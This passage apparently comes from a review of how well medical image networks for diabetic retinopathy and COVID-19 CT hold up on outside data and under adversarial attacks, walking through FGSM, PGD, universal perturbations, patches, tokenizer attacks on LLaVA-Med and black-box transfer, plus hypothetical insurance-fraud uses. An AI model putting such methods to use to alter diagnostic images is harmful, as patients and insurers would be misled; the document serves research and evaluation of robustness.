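The AUC varied more between the ten networks on images from the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues found that the extra variation was probably not just noise from a small test set (one-sided p = 0.007).

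A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the photographs to which it gives a 70% probability of disease do show disease. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A threshold that suited one network on the new camera might therefore be wrong for the other, and the hospital could not have learned this from the standard test.

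If a study compares two designs or two defences on outside images after training each only once, the one that scores higher may simply have had a luckier starting point. The study by Horry and colleagues has this weakness, as does most work that reports a single external score. Training each network several times and reporting the spread takes more computing time but needs no new patients. A hospital that plans to use one particular network must still test that exact network, because the average score of ten networks is a poor guide to how that one will perform.

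### How much of each fall is real

An external score can be lower because the new images are harder for the network, or because the internal score was too high to begin with. Silva and colleagues ran enough tests on the Soares dataset to separate the two roughly. They used a random split, a split by patient, and an outside collection. (The public Soares files don't identify patients, so they presumably had extra information.)

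| Test of networks trained on Soares images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random split of the Soares images | 98.5% |
| New patients from the Soares dataset | 86.6% |
| All 746 COVID-CT images | 58.3% |

About 12 points of the 40-point fall from the first figure to the last come from leakage rather than the change of hospital, because they disappear when the internal test also uses new patients. This split is approximate, since accuracy on new patients had a standard deviation of 10 points across the five test groups.

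A new hospital can't account for all of the other 28 points either, because COVID-CT's images are mostly figures from papers and teaching sites, not hospital files. The better transfer between Soares and COVIDx CT-2A might suggest that ordinary slices cause less trouble, but the Soares-trained network reached only 53.0% on MID-CT, whose images came straight from a hospital archive. Horry and colleagues had enlarged and cropped those images, and nobody has measured how much that contributed to the low score.

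Splitting the data by patient doesn't remove every cause of inflated scores. Nguyen and colleagues split by patient, and their internal scores were still far above the external ones. In their Texan data, all the infected patients were scanned in 2020 and all the others in 2019. If the hospital changed its scanning routine during the pandemic, a network could partly sort the patients by year. This shortcut would raise the score on new Texan patients but wouldn't help with patients in China.

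For DR, the internal scores seem less inflated. Google's network showed no measurable drop in performance between EyePACS and Messidor-2. Voets and colleagues drew their training and test photographs at random from the Kaggle collection, so the training set probably included the other eye of many test patients, but this leakage is mild. The larger problem is that the grades treated as correct change between sites, as they did for Messidor-2 and for the veterans. A network can look worse at a new site because the graders there refer milder disease. One commercial system's failure on proliferative DR is a better example of a real loss in performance, since graders rarely disagree by enough to label an eye with proliferative disease as healthy.

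None of these studies separates the effect of different patients from the effect of different equipment. Even in D'Amour's test, the images from the unfamiliar camera may have come from clinics with different patients. For DR, researchers could isolate the camera's effect by photographing the same eyes with two cameras on the same day, so that any change in the network's output must come from the photograph. A second CT scan would expose patients to more radiation, but a hospital can process the raw data from one scan at several slice thicknesses and sharpness settings and compare the network's outputs.

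## Testing with adversarial images

An external test uses existing images from another hospital, whereas in an adversarial test the researcher searches for a small change to each image that makes the network's answer wrong. For networks that read retinal photographs, this search nearly always succeeds, sometimes with changes too small for an image file to store. There is less evidence for COVID-19 CT scans, and in one study accuracy fell to zero only after the changes were plainly visible.

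### What to settle before the attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how every pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, and usually trains a substitute network, makes adversarial images for it and tries them on the real network. Black-box attackers can differ greatly in what they know, since one may know the network's design and training data while another sees only its final answers. A white-box test is a better measure of the network's robustness, because a black-box attack may fail only because the substitute was a poor copy.

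The budget should be small enough that the correct diagnosis stays the same, which is hard to check. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. Its first authors judged by eye how visible the changes were in a sample of images and calculated SSIM, a score for how similar two images are in structure. Neither check shows whether a specialist would still give the same diagnosis. To test that, eye doctors or radiologists would have to read the altered images without knowing which images had been altered. This is harder with CT because radiologists change the display window as they read, and a narrow window makes a faint pattern stand out.

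Whatever the budget, readers need it in a unit they can picture:

$$\text{change in grey levels} = \epsilon \times \frac{255}{\text{width of the pixel scale}}$$

A budget of 0.02 is 5.1 grey levels if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, and 2.6 if they are scaled from −1 to 1. Many researchers instead subtract the average pixel value of ImageNet and divide by its standard deviation, which gives a scale about 4.4 wide and makes the same budget 1.1 grey levels.

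An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. With two classes, these are the same because there is only one wrong answer. With five DR grades, an untargeted attack counts as successful if it changes the model's answer from grade 3 to grade 4, even though the patient would see a specialist either way. Studies of DR grading should therefore also report how many attacked photographs cross the line between grades 1 and 2, where referral begins.

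Papers also differ in which images they count. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 60 afterwards. Its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 25% if only the 80 originally correct images count, 20% if all 100 count, and 40% if every wrong answer after the attack counts as a success. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) reports the fooling rate, which is the share of all images whose predicted class changes, even from wrong to right. For targeted attacks, it reports the share of images that the network assigns to the chosen class. In a balanced set with four classes, that share is already about 25% before the attack.

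Wrong labels distort all of these figures, because an attack pushes the network's prediction away from the recorded label even when that label is wrong. If accuracy falls to 0% in a two-class test, the network classifies every mislabelled image correctly.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the simplest attack. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, FGSM calculates how the loss depends on each pixel and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

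$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ has one number per pixel value, and the sign of each number shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss. The attack then changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed in the direction that raises the loss.

As an example, take an image with four pixels and a network that multiplies each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. If the score is above zero, the network diagnoses disease. The image really does show disease, so the attack has to lower the score. It darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, here by 12 grey levels:

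| Pixel | Weight | Grey level before | Sign of gradient | Grey level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 120 | − | 108 |
| 2 | −3 | 60 | + | 72 |
| 3 | 2 | 180 | − | 168 |
| 4 | −5 | 100 | + | 112 |

The score falls from 160/255, or 0.63, to −8/255, or −0.03. If the network converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of disease drops from 65% to 49%, and the diagnosis changes.

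Twelve grey levels is a large change, but real images have far more pixels, so a smaller change is enough. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each has a weight of only 0.001 or −0.001, and the score again starts at 0.63. Changing every value by two grey levels, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or 1.18, to −0.55. Random changes of two grey levels up or down would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.003. The attack is about 390 times as effective as random noise of the same size because every change lowers the score.

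### Why one step can miss

FGSM finds the most harmful change if the score is a linear function of the pixels, as in the example. In a real network the function is nonlinear, so a single large step can overshoot.

Suppose the disease score depends on the change $d$ to one pixel, in grey levels, as

$$s(d) = \frac{(d-2)^2}{4} - \frac{1}{2},$$

and the budget is 4. The unaltered image scores 0.5, which is correct. The slope at $d=0$ tells the attacker to brighten the pixel, so FGSM goes straight to $d=4$, where the score is 0.5 again. The attack has failed, and the researcher records the image as robust. But at $d=1$ the score is −0.25, well within the budget, and the diagnosis is wrong.

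Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. With a step of one grey level, PGD immediately produces the wrong diagnosis in the example. Researchers often start it from several random points within the budget, in case one search gets stuck.

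A one-step test can also overstate robustness when the gradient gives no useful direction. If a network is extremely confident, the computer may round its gradient to zero, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient, but harmful changes to the image still exist.

Since any attack can miss harmful changes, a few checks help show whether the search was reasonably thorough. Robust accuracy should level off as the researcher adds steps and restarts. It should never rise when the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. With a huge budget, it should reach zero, since the attacker could then replace the whole image.

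### One pattern for every image

FGSM and PGD calculate a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images when added to them. Hirano and colleagues build one by starting with a blank pattern and working through the training images in random order. For each image, they calculate an FGSM step and add it to the pattern, keeping the pattern within a fixed maximum size. They run up to 15 iterations and then measure the pattern's effect on test images.

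One of the three tasks in their paper is to sort OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, into four classes: new vessels under the retina, diabetic macular oedema, drusen (deposits that come with ageing) and normal. The paper calls this the classification of "referable diabetic retinopathy", and later studies may cite the paper as an attack on DR grading. However, only diabetic macular oedema is a complication of diabetes, and none of the four classes is a DR grade.

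An Inception V3 network classified 95.5% of these scans correctly when they were unaltered. Hirano and colleagues limited the pattern to 6% of the average image's brightest value, or about 15 grey levels. The pattern changed the network's answer for 73.9% of the test scans (the fooling rate), compared with 3.4% for a random pattern of the same maximum size. Fooling rates for the other six networks were between 72.3% and 74.9%.

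Those rates are close together because the attack made Inception V3 classify most scans as new vessels, whatever they showed. The test set had equal numbers of each class, so giving every scan that answer would change about three quarters of the predictions. The fooling rate was therefore near the highest possible for an attack that pushes every scan into one class. In a clinic, the mistake would mostly send healthy people to a specialist, which is expensive but less dangerous than missing disease.

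### Attacks on retinal photographs

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-50 they had trained on Kaggle/EyePACS fundus photographs to detect referable diabetic retinopathy. They kept each patient's photographs in the same data split. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.02, and also tried adversarial patches, which cover part of the photograph with a conspicuous pattern designed to work on any image.

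| Test photographs | Accuracy | AUC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 0.910 | 90.4% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 100.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 0.002 | 90.9% |
| Patch from a real photograph | 78.5% | 0.828 | 80.8% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.000 | 99.2% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 0.000 | 97.5% |

An AUC of zero is far worse than guessing and means that every healthy eye scored higher than every diseased one. The attack used the correct labels to push each score in the wrong direction. The network also assigned full confidence to its wrong answers, so a clinic that rechecked only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them.

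The patches taken from real photographs serve as a control. Finlayson and colleagues made them from the images that the network most strongly assigned to the class they wanted, and these patches lowered its accuracy by only 12.5 points. Covering part of the retina therefore explains little of the accuracy lost to the adversarial patches.

The black-box result is less impressive than it looks, because the substitute network had the same design as the network under attack. Finlayson and colleagues also don't state their pixel scale. The attack could change each pixel by up to 5 grey levels if the scale ran from 0 to 1, or half that if it ran from −1 to 1, but both changes are small. Their network was a fairly weak stand-in for a screening product. They compare its AUC of 0.910 with 0.936 for Google's network, but Google reported 0.99.

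Some newer medical AI models first pass the image through a tokenizer, a network that converts it into a sequence of codes from a fixed set. A second model may then classify the codes directly, rebuild an image from them and classify that, or use them to answer questions in words. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four tokenizers with 50-step PGD. For DR, they used 256 APTOS photographs, half of them showing referable disease.

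When they attacked an ordinary classifier directly, its AUC fell to 0.00 at every budget they tried. The main text gives these budgets on a scale from −1 to 1, so the smallest, 0.5/255, is a quarter of a grey level. (Some table captions mention a "pixel convention", which could mean that the real changes were twice as large.)

They also designed an attack that needs neither the diagnosis nor the classifier. It uses only the tokenizer's weights, which are public, and pushes the image's internal representation as far as it can past the boundaries between codes. This is how it affected the AUC of classifiers that read the APTOS codes directly:

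| Budget in grey levels | MedITok | UniTok | FSQ | LlamaGen VQ-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| ¼ | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| ½ | 0.570 | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.879 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.511 | 0.547 | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.398 | 0.491 | 0.734 |

MedITok, the only tokenizer trained for medical images, was the most fragile. But when the second model rebuilt an image from MedITok's codes and classified the result, a change of one grey level lowered the AUC only from 0.995 to 0.978. An attack that did use the diagnosis and the classifier was instead more damaging when images were rebuilt. Averaged over APTOS, chest X-rays and skin images, it reduced the AUC for rebuilt images to 0.013 or less with every tokenizer, but the AUC for direct reading of the codes stayed between 0.74 and 0.78. A robustness figure for a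 tokenizer is therefore of little use without a description of how the codes are used afterwards.

The damage came from how far the representation moved, and changing the codes was not enough to cause it. Loughzali and colleagues ran a second version of the label-free attack that stopped pushing once a code had changed. Both versions changed nearly all the codes, but MedITok's average AUC fell only to 0.87 under the second, compared with 0.24 under the first.

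Loughzali and colleagues also tried the first version on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok to process them. LLaVA-Med correctly classified DR as referable or not in 17 of 20 APTOS photographs. Among those 17, a change of one grey level made it miss disease in 4 of the 10 diseased eyes and report disease in 6 of the 7 healthy ones. Its accuracy across all 20 was 45% with changes of up to one grey level, 25% with up to two and 40% with up to four. Accuracy under the worst possible changes can't rise when larger changes are allowed, so the 40% overstates LLaVA-Med's robustness. The attack missed some harmful changes at the four-level limit, which is unsurprising because it didn't use the question or the answer.

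### A COVID-19 network that was weak to begin with

*The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning System* (Li and Liu, 2023) reports that an FGSM attack reduced accuracy on COVID-negative images from 80% to 0%. Li and Liu trained a ResNet-50 on the COVID-CT dataset, whose positive images come from figures in papers. Their test set had 35 positive and 40 negative images, and they attacked only the negatives.

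The network was poor even without an attack, with an accuracy of 76.27%. Li and Liu call this figure an average. A single run on 75 images could not produce it, since 57 correct answers would give 76.0% and 58 would give 77.3%, but it would fit five runs with 286 correct answers out of 375 in total.

The budget matters more than the clean accuracy. These are the results for the 40 negative images:

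| Budget | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 31 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 22 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 17.5% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

Li and Liu say that people could not see the change at an attack budget of 0.1 but could at 0.3. The attack changed no results at 0.1 and made the network misclassify two more images at 0.3. Accuracy reached zero only at 0.9. The study therefore doesn't show that an invisible change can defeat this network.

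Li and Liu don't give the pixel scale either. If it ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.9 would allow changes of 230 grey levels out of 255, and little of the lung would remain visible. If they used the ImageNet scale, the same budget would allow changes of about 52 grey levels. The ImageNet scale fits their description better, since a budget of 0.1 would then allow changes of about 6 grey levels, which someone could plausibly overlook.

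The results don't show that the network is robust to small changes, either. Li and Liu calculated the gradient only once for each image and moved further in the same direction, so they may have missed harmful changes at 0.1 that PGD would have found. They also report no results for random noise of the same size. Random noise of 0.9 might have made the images just as unreadable, in which case the fall to 0% would only show which answer the network gives for unreadable images.

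### Two diseases and budgets a thousand times apart

Qi, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks*, attacked networks for both diseases. One graded DR in photographs from APTOS and Kaggle/EyePACS. The other, a U-Net, outlined the lungs in 20 CT scans of COVID-19 patients but did not diagnose the disease.

Their own attack, SMIA, has two aims. Like PGD, it pushes the network's answer away from the correct one. It also blurs the perturbation and tries to keep the network's answer the same with the blurred version as with the sharp one. Qi and colleagues argue that this stops the search from getting stuck on a change that works only by a narrow margin. They used a budget of 0.00005 for DR grading and 0.05 for CT, and ran every attack for ten steps:

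| Attack | APTOS accuracy | Kaggle accuracy | CT accuracy | CT overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.28% | 75.64% | 87.82% | 93.57% |
| "FGSM" | 69.35% | 58.91% | 69.16% | 83.66% |
| PGD | 67.46% | 56.89% | 69.40% | 83.69% |
| SMIA | 57.37% | 51.26% | 60.82% | 79.18% |

The overlap, or Jaccard index, is the area that the network's outline and the correct outline share, divided by the total area they cover. The share of correctly labelled pixels can't be lower than the overlap for the same region, but it is lower in these results. Qi and colleagues must therefore have calculated the two CT columns over different regions or classes.

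The "FGSM" in the table is not the one-step method. *Stabilized Medical Image Attacks* also reports "FGSM" results after 15, 20 and 25 iterations on another task, so the near-tie between FGSM and PGD does not show whether a single step is enough.

To convert the budgets to grey levels, one needs the pixel scale and a rule for adding up the ten steps. The main text gives neither. It defines each change as $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, but doesn't say whether $\epsilon$ also limits the total. If it does, the total is the same as one step. If it doesn't, the total could be ten times as large:

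| Pixel scale | DR, one step | DR, ten steps | CT, one step | CT, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 13 | 128 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 6 | 64 |
| ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.03 | 3 | 29 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

On every scale, the DR change stays far below half a grey level. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. If the attack starts from whole levels, saving the result in such a file rounds every pixel back to its original value, so the network receives the original photograph. Such an attack works only if it changes the pixel values in memory, after the computer has loaded the file.

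The perturbation could partly survive rounding if someone saved the image after resizing. Software usually resizes a photograph before passing it to the network, and the resized pixels can have values between two levels. A change of 0.13 levels could then push up to about 13% of the values across a rounding boundary, moving each of them by a full level. The resulting patchy perturbation might or might not still fool the network. An attacker who planned for rounding could also search directly for changes of one whole level. The results of Loughzali and colleagues suggest that such a search would often succeed on DR photographs.

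The DR changes may not have been this small. Qi and colleagues report perturbation variances of 0.023 to 0.126 for DR. If no pixel changes by more than $b$, the variance can't exceed $b^2$. Ten steps of 0.00005 give a maximum variance of 0.00000025, or about 0.016 in squared grey levels if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1. Both are below the reported range, so either the variances are in some other unit or the changes were larger than the stated budget implies. One sentence in the paper describes adding the gradient itself to the image, without taking its sign. If the attack worked that way, $\epsilon$ would not limit the change.

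The experiment can't show that DR networks are a thousand times as fragile as CT networks, even though the two budgets differ by that factor. The main reason is that Qi and colleagues tested each task at only one budget, so nobody knows how the DR network would do at 0.05 or the CT network at 0.00005. The scores also measure different things. The DR figures are shares of photographs graded correctly, and the CT figures measure how well a network outlined the lungs. A slightly worse outline lowers the CT score slightly, but a grade is either right or wrong. In addition, the networks had different designs, and the CT results come from only 20 scans. A fair comparison would need the same kind of task for both diseases and a curve of robust accuracy over a shared range of grey levels.

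The budget also explains why two studies of Kaggle photographs seem to conflict. PGD left Qi's network with 57% accuracy and Finlayson's with 0%, but Finlayson's budget was 400 times as large if both studies used the same pixel scale.

### Fraud, access and the use of a worst case

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine is an attractive target for attackers because so much money depends on diagnoses. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud there cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already choose billing codes to get the highest payment. If insurers began to require a network to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, a dishonest provider could alter images to get that confirmation.

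Submitting another patient's photograph would be simpler, but an insurer's software could detect the swap because retinal images are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial image avoids this problem because it still shows the right patient's eye. The provider could also alter images only in borderline cases, where specialists disagree, so a human reviewer would struggle to prove the network's answer wrong.

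In their example from eye care, the attacker is an insurer that must pay for vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel inside the eye, whenever a network confirms DR. The insurer adds noise to mildly positive photographs to avoid the cost. The scenario is not very convincing, because vitrectomy is for advanced disease and a surgeon would examine the eye before operating. In another example, an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens so that every patient appears to have DR.

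Finlayson and colleagues present these cases as hypothetical. Li and Liu also warn of insurance fraud, committed by turning negative COVID-19 scans into positive ones, but they describe no actual instance, and a PCR test could contradict the false result. Without documented cases, the argument depends on whether an attack would be worth the trouble. An attacker using PGD needs access to the particular image before the network reads it and, for a white-box attack, the network's weights, which a company can keep secret. Someone who can alter files on a hospital's computers may also be able to alter the written report, and a dishonest doctor can enter a false billing code without knowing anything about neural networks.

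Some attacks need less access. The patch on the lens needs no access to files, although anyone who looked at the photograph would notice it. The attack on LLaVA-Med used only weights that anyone can download. A system that makes decisions without a doctor is more exposed to both attacks.

In control tests, random noise did little harm. LLaVA-Med correctly answered 98% of basic questions about the type of image and the part of the body with random noise of four grey levels, but only 1% with an attack of the same size. Hirano's random patterns also changed few diagnoses. These results count against the argument that adversarial tests are useful because the same failures could happen by accident. Loughzali and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise from cameras, compression or transmission could have the same effect as an attack, and Qi and colleagues make a similar point about artefacts in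 CT scans. Real artefacts aren't random noise, so they may do more harm, but researchers have to test them directly.

A better reason to run worst-case tests is that they show what a network's diagnosis depends on. If changing every pixel by one grey level makes a network diagnose disease in a healthy retina, the network is responding to patterns that no eye doctor uses, even if no one ever exploits them. These tests can help researchers compare networks and find faults that average performance on ordinary images would hide. To claim that a clinic is at risk of attack, researchers would also need to show who could alter its images and why that person wouldn't simply change the report.

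## What changes the measured vulnerability

Attacks on DR networks often reduce accuracy to zero with pixel changes of a few grey levels or less, but the result depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with medicine, such as the number of classes, the network's starting weights and what the attacker knows. Some researchers nevertheless take these results to mean that medical networks are easier to fool than networks for everyday photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu et al., 2019) is the main source for this claim, and later papers, such as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2021), repeat it as a finding.

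### Medical images against everyday photographs

Ma and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had ImageNet weights and trained it separately on three two-class tasks. These were referable DR in Kaggle/EyePACS photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. They then ran white-box attacks with FGSM, PGD and two other iterative methods. The basic iterative method (BIM) works like PGD but starts from the unaltered image. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) tries to push the score of the correct class below that of its closest rival. This is the accuracy they measured with a budget of 1/255:

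| Attack | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The pixels were scaled from −1 to 1, so the perturbation budget is only half a grey level if it uses the same scale. The diabetic retinopathy (DR) result is believable because Loughzali and colleagues also made an ordinary DR classifier fail with changes of a quarter of a grey level.

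The comparison with everyday photographs is much weaker. Ma and colleagues give no accuracy figures of their own for attacks on such photographs, and instead cite a 2017 paper by Kurakin and colleagues in which targeted attacks generally needed a budget of more than 8/255. Ma and colleagues used untargeted attacks, so the two figures come from attacks with different goals.

The number of classes also differed. ImageNet networks usually choose between 1,000 classes, so a targeted attack on one of them has to produce a particular wrong answer out of 999 instead of the only one there is. An untargeted attack should instead get easier as classes are added, because there are more wrong answers to land on. Ma and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with a budget of 0.3/255:

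| Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after FGSM | Share of correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 16.3% | 17% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 10.1% | 11% |
| 4 | 84.3% | 3.0% | 4% |

The last column divides accuracy after the attack by clean accuracy. Networks with more classes were less accurate to begin with, but they also lost a larger share of their correct answers. However, the two-class X-ray network had an AUC of only 0.61, so it could barely rank collapsed lungs above the others. A network with five DR grades may not follow exactly the same pattern.

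Pre-training also differed, because the medical networks were trained first on ImageNet and then on medical images, whereas an ImageNet network is tested on the kind of image it was first trained on. Resolution was closer to equal, since Ma and colleagues say their images were the same size as ImageNet's. However, they also mention CIFAR-10, whose everyday images are only 32 pixels wide.

The comparison between DR networks and networks for everyday photographs doesn't hold class count, pre-training or the attacker's goal constant. A fairer test would train the same architecture once on two kinds of everyday object and once on two DR classes, with equal numbers of images and the same starting weights, then run the same untargeted attack on both networks over a range of budgets. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that DR networks are extremely fragile under white-box attack,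 but not that they are more fragile than comparable networks for everyday photographs.

Medical images may also be too varied for a single conclusion about their vulnerability. Qi and colleagues point out that CT scans, fundus photographs and endoscopic images differ greatly. In experiments, Ma and colleagues found that FGSM reduced the skin network's accuracy to 30% and the DR network's to about 1%.

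### Fine texture and oversized networks

One of two explanations Ma and colleagues offer for the fragility they found is that medical images contain a lot of fine biological texture. They drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss depends on each pixel, and found that the sensitive areas in some medical images were much larger than in everyday photographs. A small change therefore has more places where it can affect the model's answer. They concede that this is only part of the explanation, because everyday photographs can also have complex textures.

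Ma and colleagues give more weight to the size of the networks. They argue that ResNet-50, which was designed to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 classes, is too complex for a simple medical task. When they looked at a middle layer, they found that the network had extracted simpler patterns from medical images than from everyday photographs. They also moved images by up to 8/255 in two harmful directions and plotted the loss, which rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the everyday ones.

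A steep loss explains why a small change is enough, but it doesn't show that the network's size caused the steepness. Testing that would have required training smaller and larger networks on the same photographs and attacking them all. Other causes are possible. For example, training each network for 300 passes through the data may have made it overconfident.

### Why the altered images were easy to detect

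Ma and colleagues also found that a second program could nearly always tell altered images from unaltered ones. It used the network's deep features, which are numbers from one of the last layers that summarise the image before the network classifies it. A simple classifier trained on these features had a detection AUC of at least 0.9997 for retinal photographs and at least 0.98 for all three kinds of image. A method that measured how closely an image's features resembled those of training images from the same class had an AUC of at least 0.99 for all three. Ma and colleagues say that such detectors often have AUCs below 0.80 against some attacks on everyday photographs.

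A detector that used distances to neighbouring images in every layer scored 0.94 or more on retinal photographs, but only 0.65 against FGSM on skin photographs. Detectors trained on deep features from one attack, however, recognised the other attacks perfectly.

The researchers' explanation is that the attacks disturbed large areas outside the lesions. Heat maps of the altered medical images showed the network's attention moving from the lesion to regions irrelevant to diagnosis. In an altered photograph of a cat, the attention moved only from the ear to the face.

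These attacks were not designed to avoid detection. BIM and PGD keep increasing the loss after the network's prediction has changed, which may push the deep features further from normal than necessary. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack concentrated on diseased regions might fool both the network and the detector. The high detection scores therefore apply to attacks by someone who doesn't know about the detector.

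### When the attacker has to use a substitute

Gerda Bortsova and colleagues studied black-box attacks in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. Their attacker cannot send images to the real network to see how it responds, so has to rely on a substitute network.

They used three large public collections:

- 88,702 Kaggle/EyePACS photographs, for referable DR
- 112,120 chest X-rays, for 14 kinds of finding
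- 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, for spread of breast cancer

They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 models on each collection and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. In most experiments, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels. They judged this the largest change that was still subtle in all three kinds of image.

Shuffling the attack's changes among the pixels tests whether noise alone causes the damage. Retinal networks trained from random starting weights had an AUC of 0.86 on unaltered photographs. FGSM lowered it to 0.44, while the shuffled changes lowered it only to 0.85. But at a perturbation budget of 0.06, the shuffled FGSM changes lowered it to 0.73, so part of the damage from larger attacks is ordinary image corruption.

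On the retinal photographs, FGSM transferred better than PGD, which lowered the AUC only to 0.56. PGD is usually the stronger attack in white-box tests. It may fit its changes so closely to the substitute network that they work less well on another network. A black-box test that uses only PGD can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

### Shared starting weights

The starting weights made a large difference. In the next table, the real network and the substitute have the same design and training images, and each started from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The figures are AUCs averaged over both designs, and those for attacked images are also averaged over both attacks. A lower AUC on attacked images means a more successful attack.

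| Real network | Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

For retinal photographs, the black-box attack was as effective as a white-box one when the substitute and target networks both started from ImageNet weights. This was because the two networks were similar, not because pre-training made the substitute better at producing attacks. Against a target that started from random weights, the pre-trained substitute did worse than one that also started from random weights.

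Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks make similar decisions because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. The effect was also present when the two networks had different designs. In that case, the AUC on retinal images fell to 0.24 if both networks started with ImageNet weights and to 0.55 if both started with random ones. Identical starting weights can't be the whole cause, since networks with different designs can't share exactly the same weights.

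The lymph-node images showed the opposite pattern, with attacks transferring less between pre-trained networks than between randomly initialized ones. Pre-training had not improved accuracy on these images, while it had helped most on the retinal images, where attacks transferred most. Bortsova and colleagues see a link between the accuracy gain and the transfer, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

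### Public data and private systems

Bortsova and colleagues then changed the substitute's training images. They split each collection into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the real network on one half and the substitute on the same half, the other half, or half of the other half. All the networks started from random weights.

| Substitute's training images | Retina, same design | Retina, different design | Chest X-ray, same design | Lymph node, same design |
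|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the real network's | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same number, other patients | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Half as many, other patients | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Attacks did less damage when the attacker had images of different patients from those used to train the target model, even though all the images came from the same collection. A private hospital's photographs would probably also be taken with different cameras and graded by different people, which might reduce transfer further, but Bortsova and colleagues did not test this.

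Most black-box tests give the attacker much more help. In the test by Finlayson and colleagues, where accuracy fell almost to zero, the substitute network shared the real network's design and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, its training data too. Bortsova and colleagues found a similar collapse when they matched the design, data and ImageNet weights. These results show what happens when an attacker copies the developer's methods and data almost exactly. A company that trains its own design on its own patient data would be harder to attack this way.

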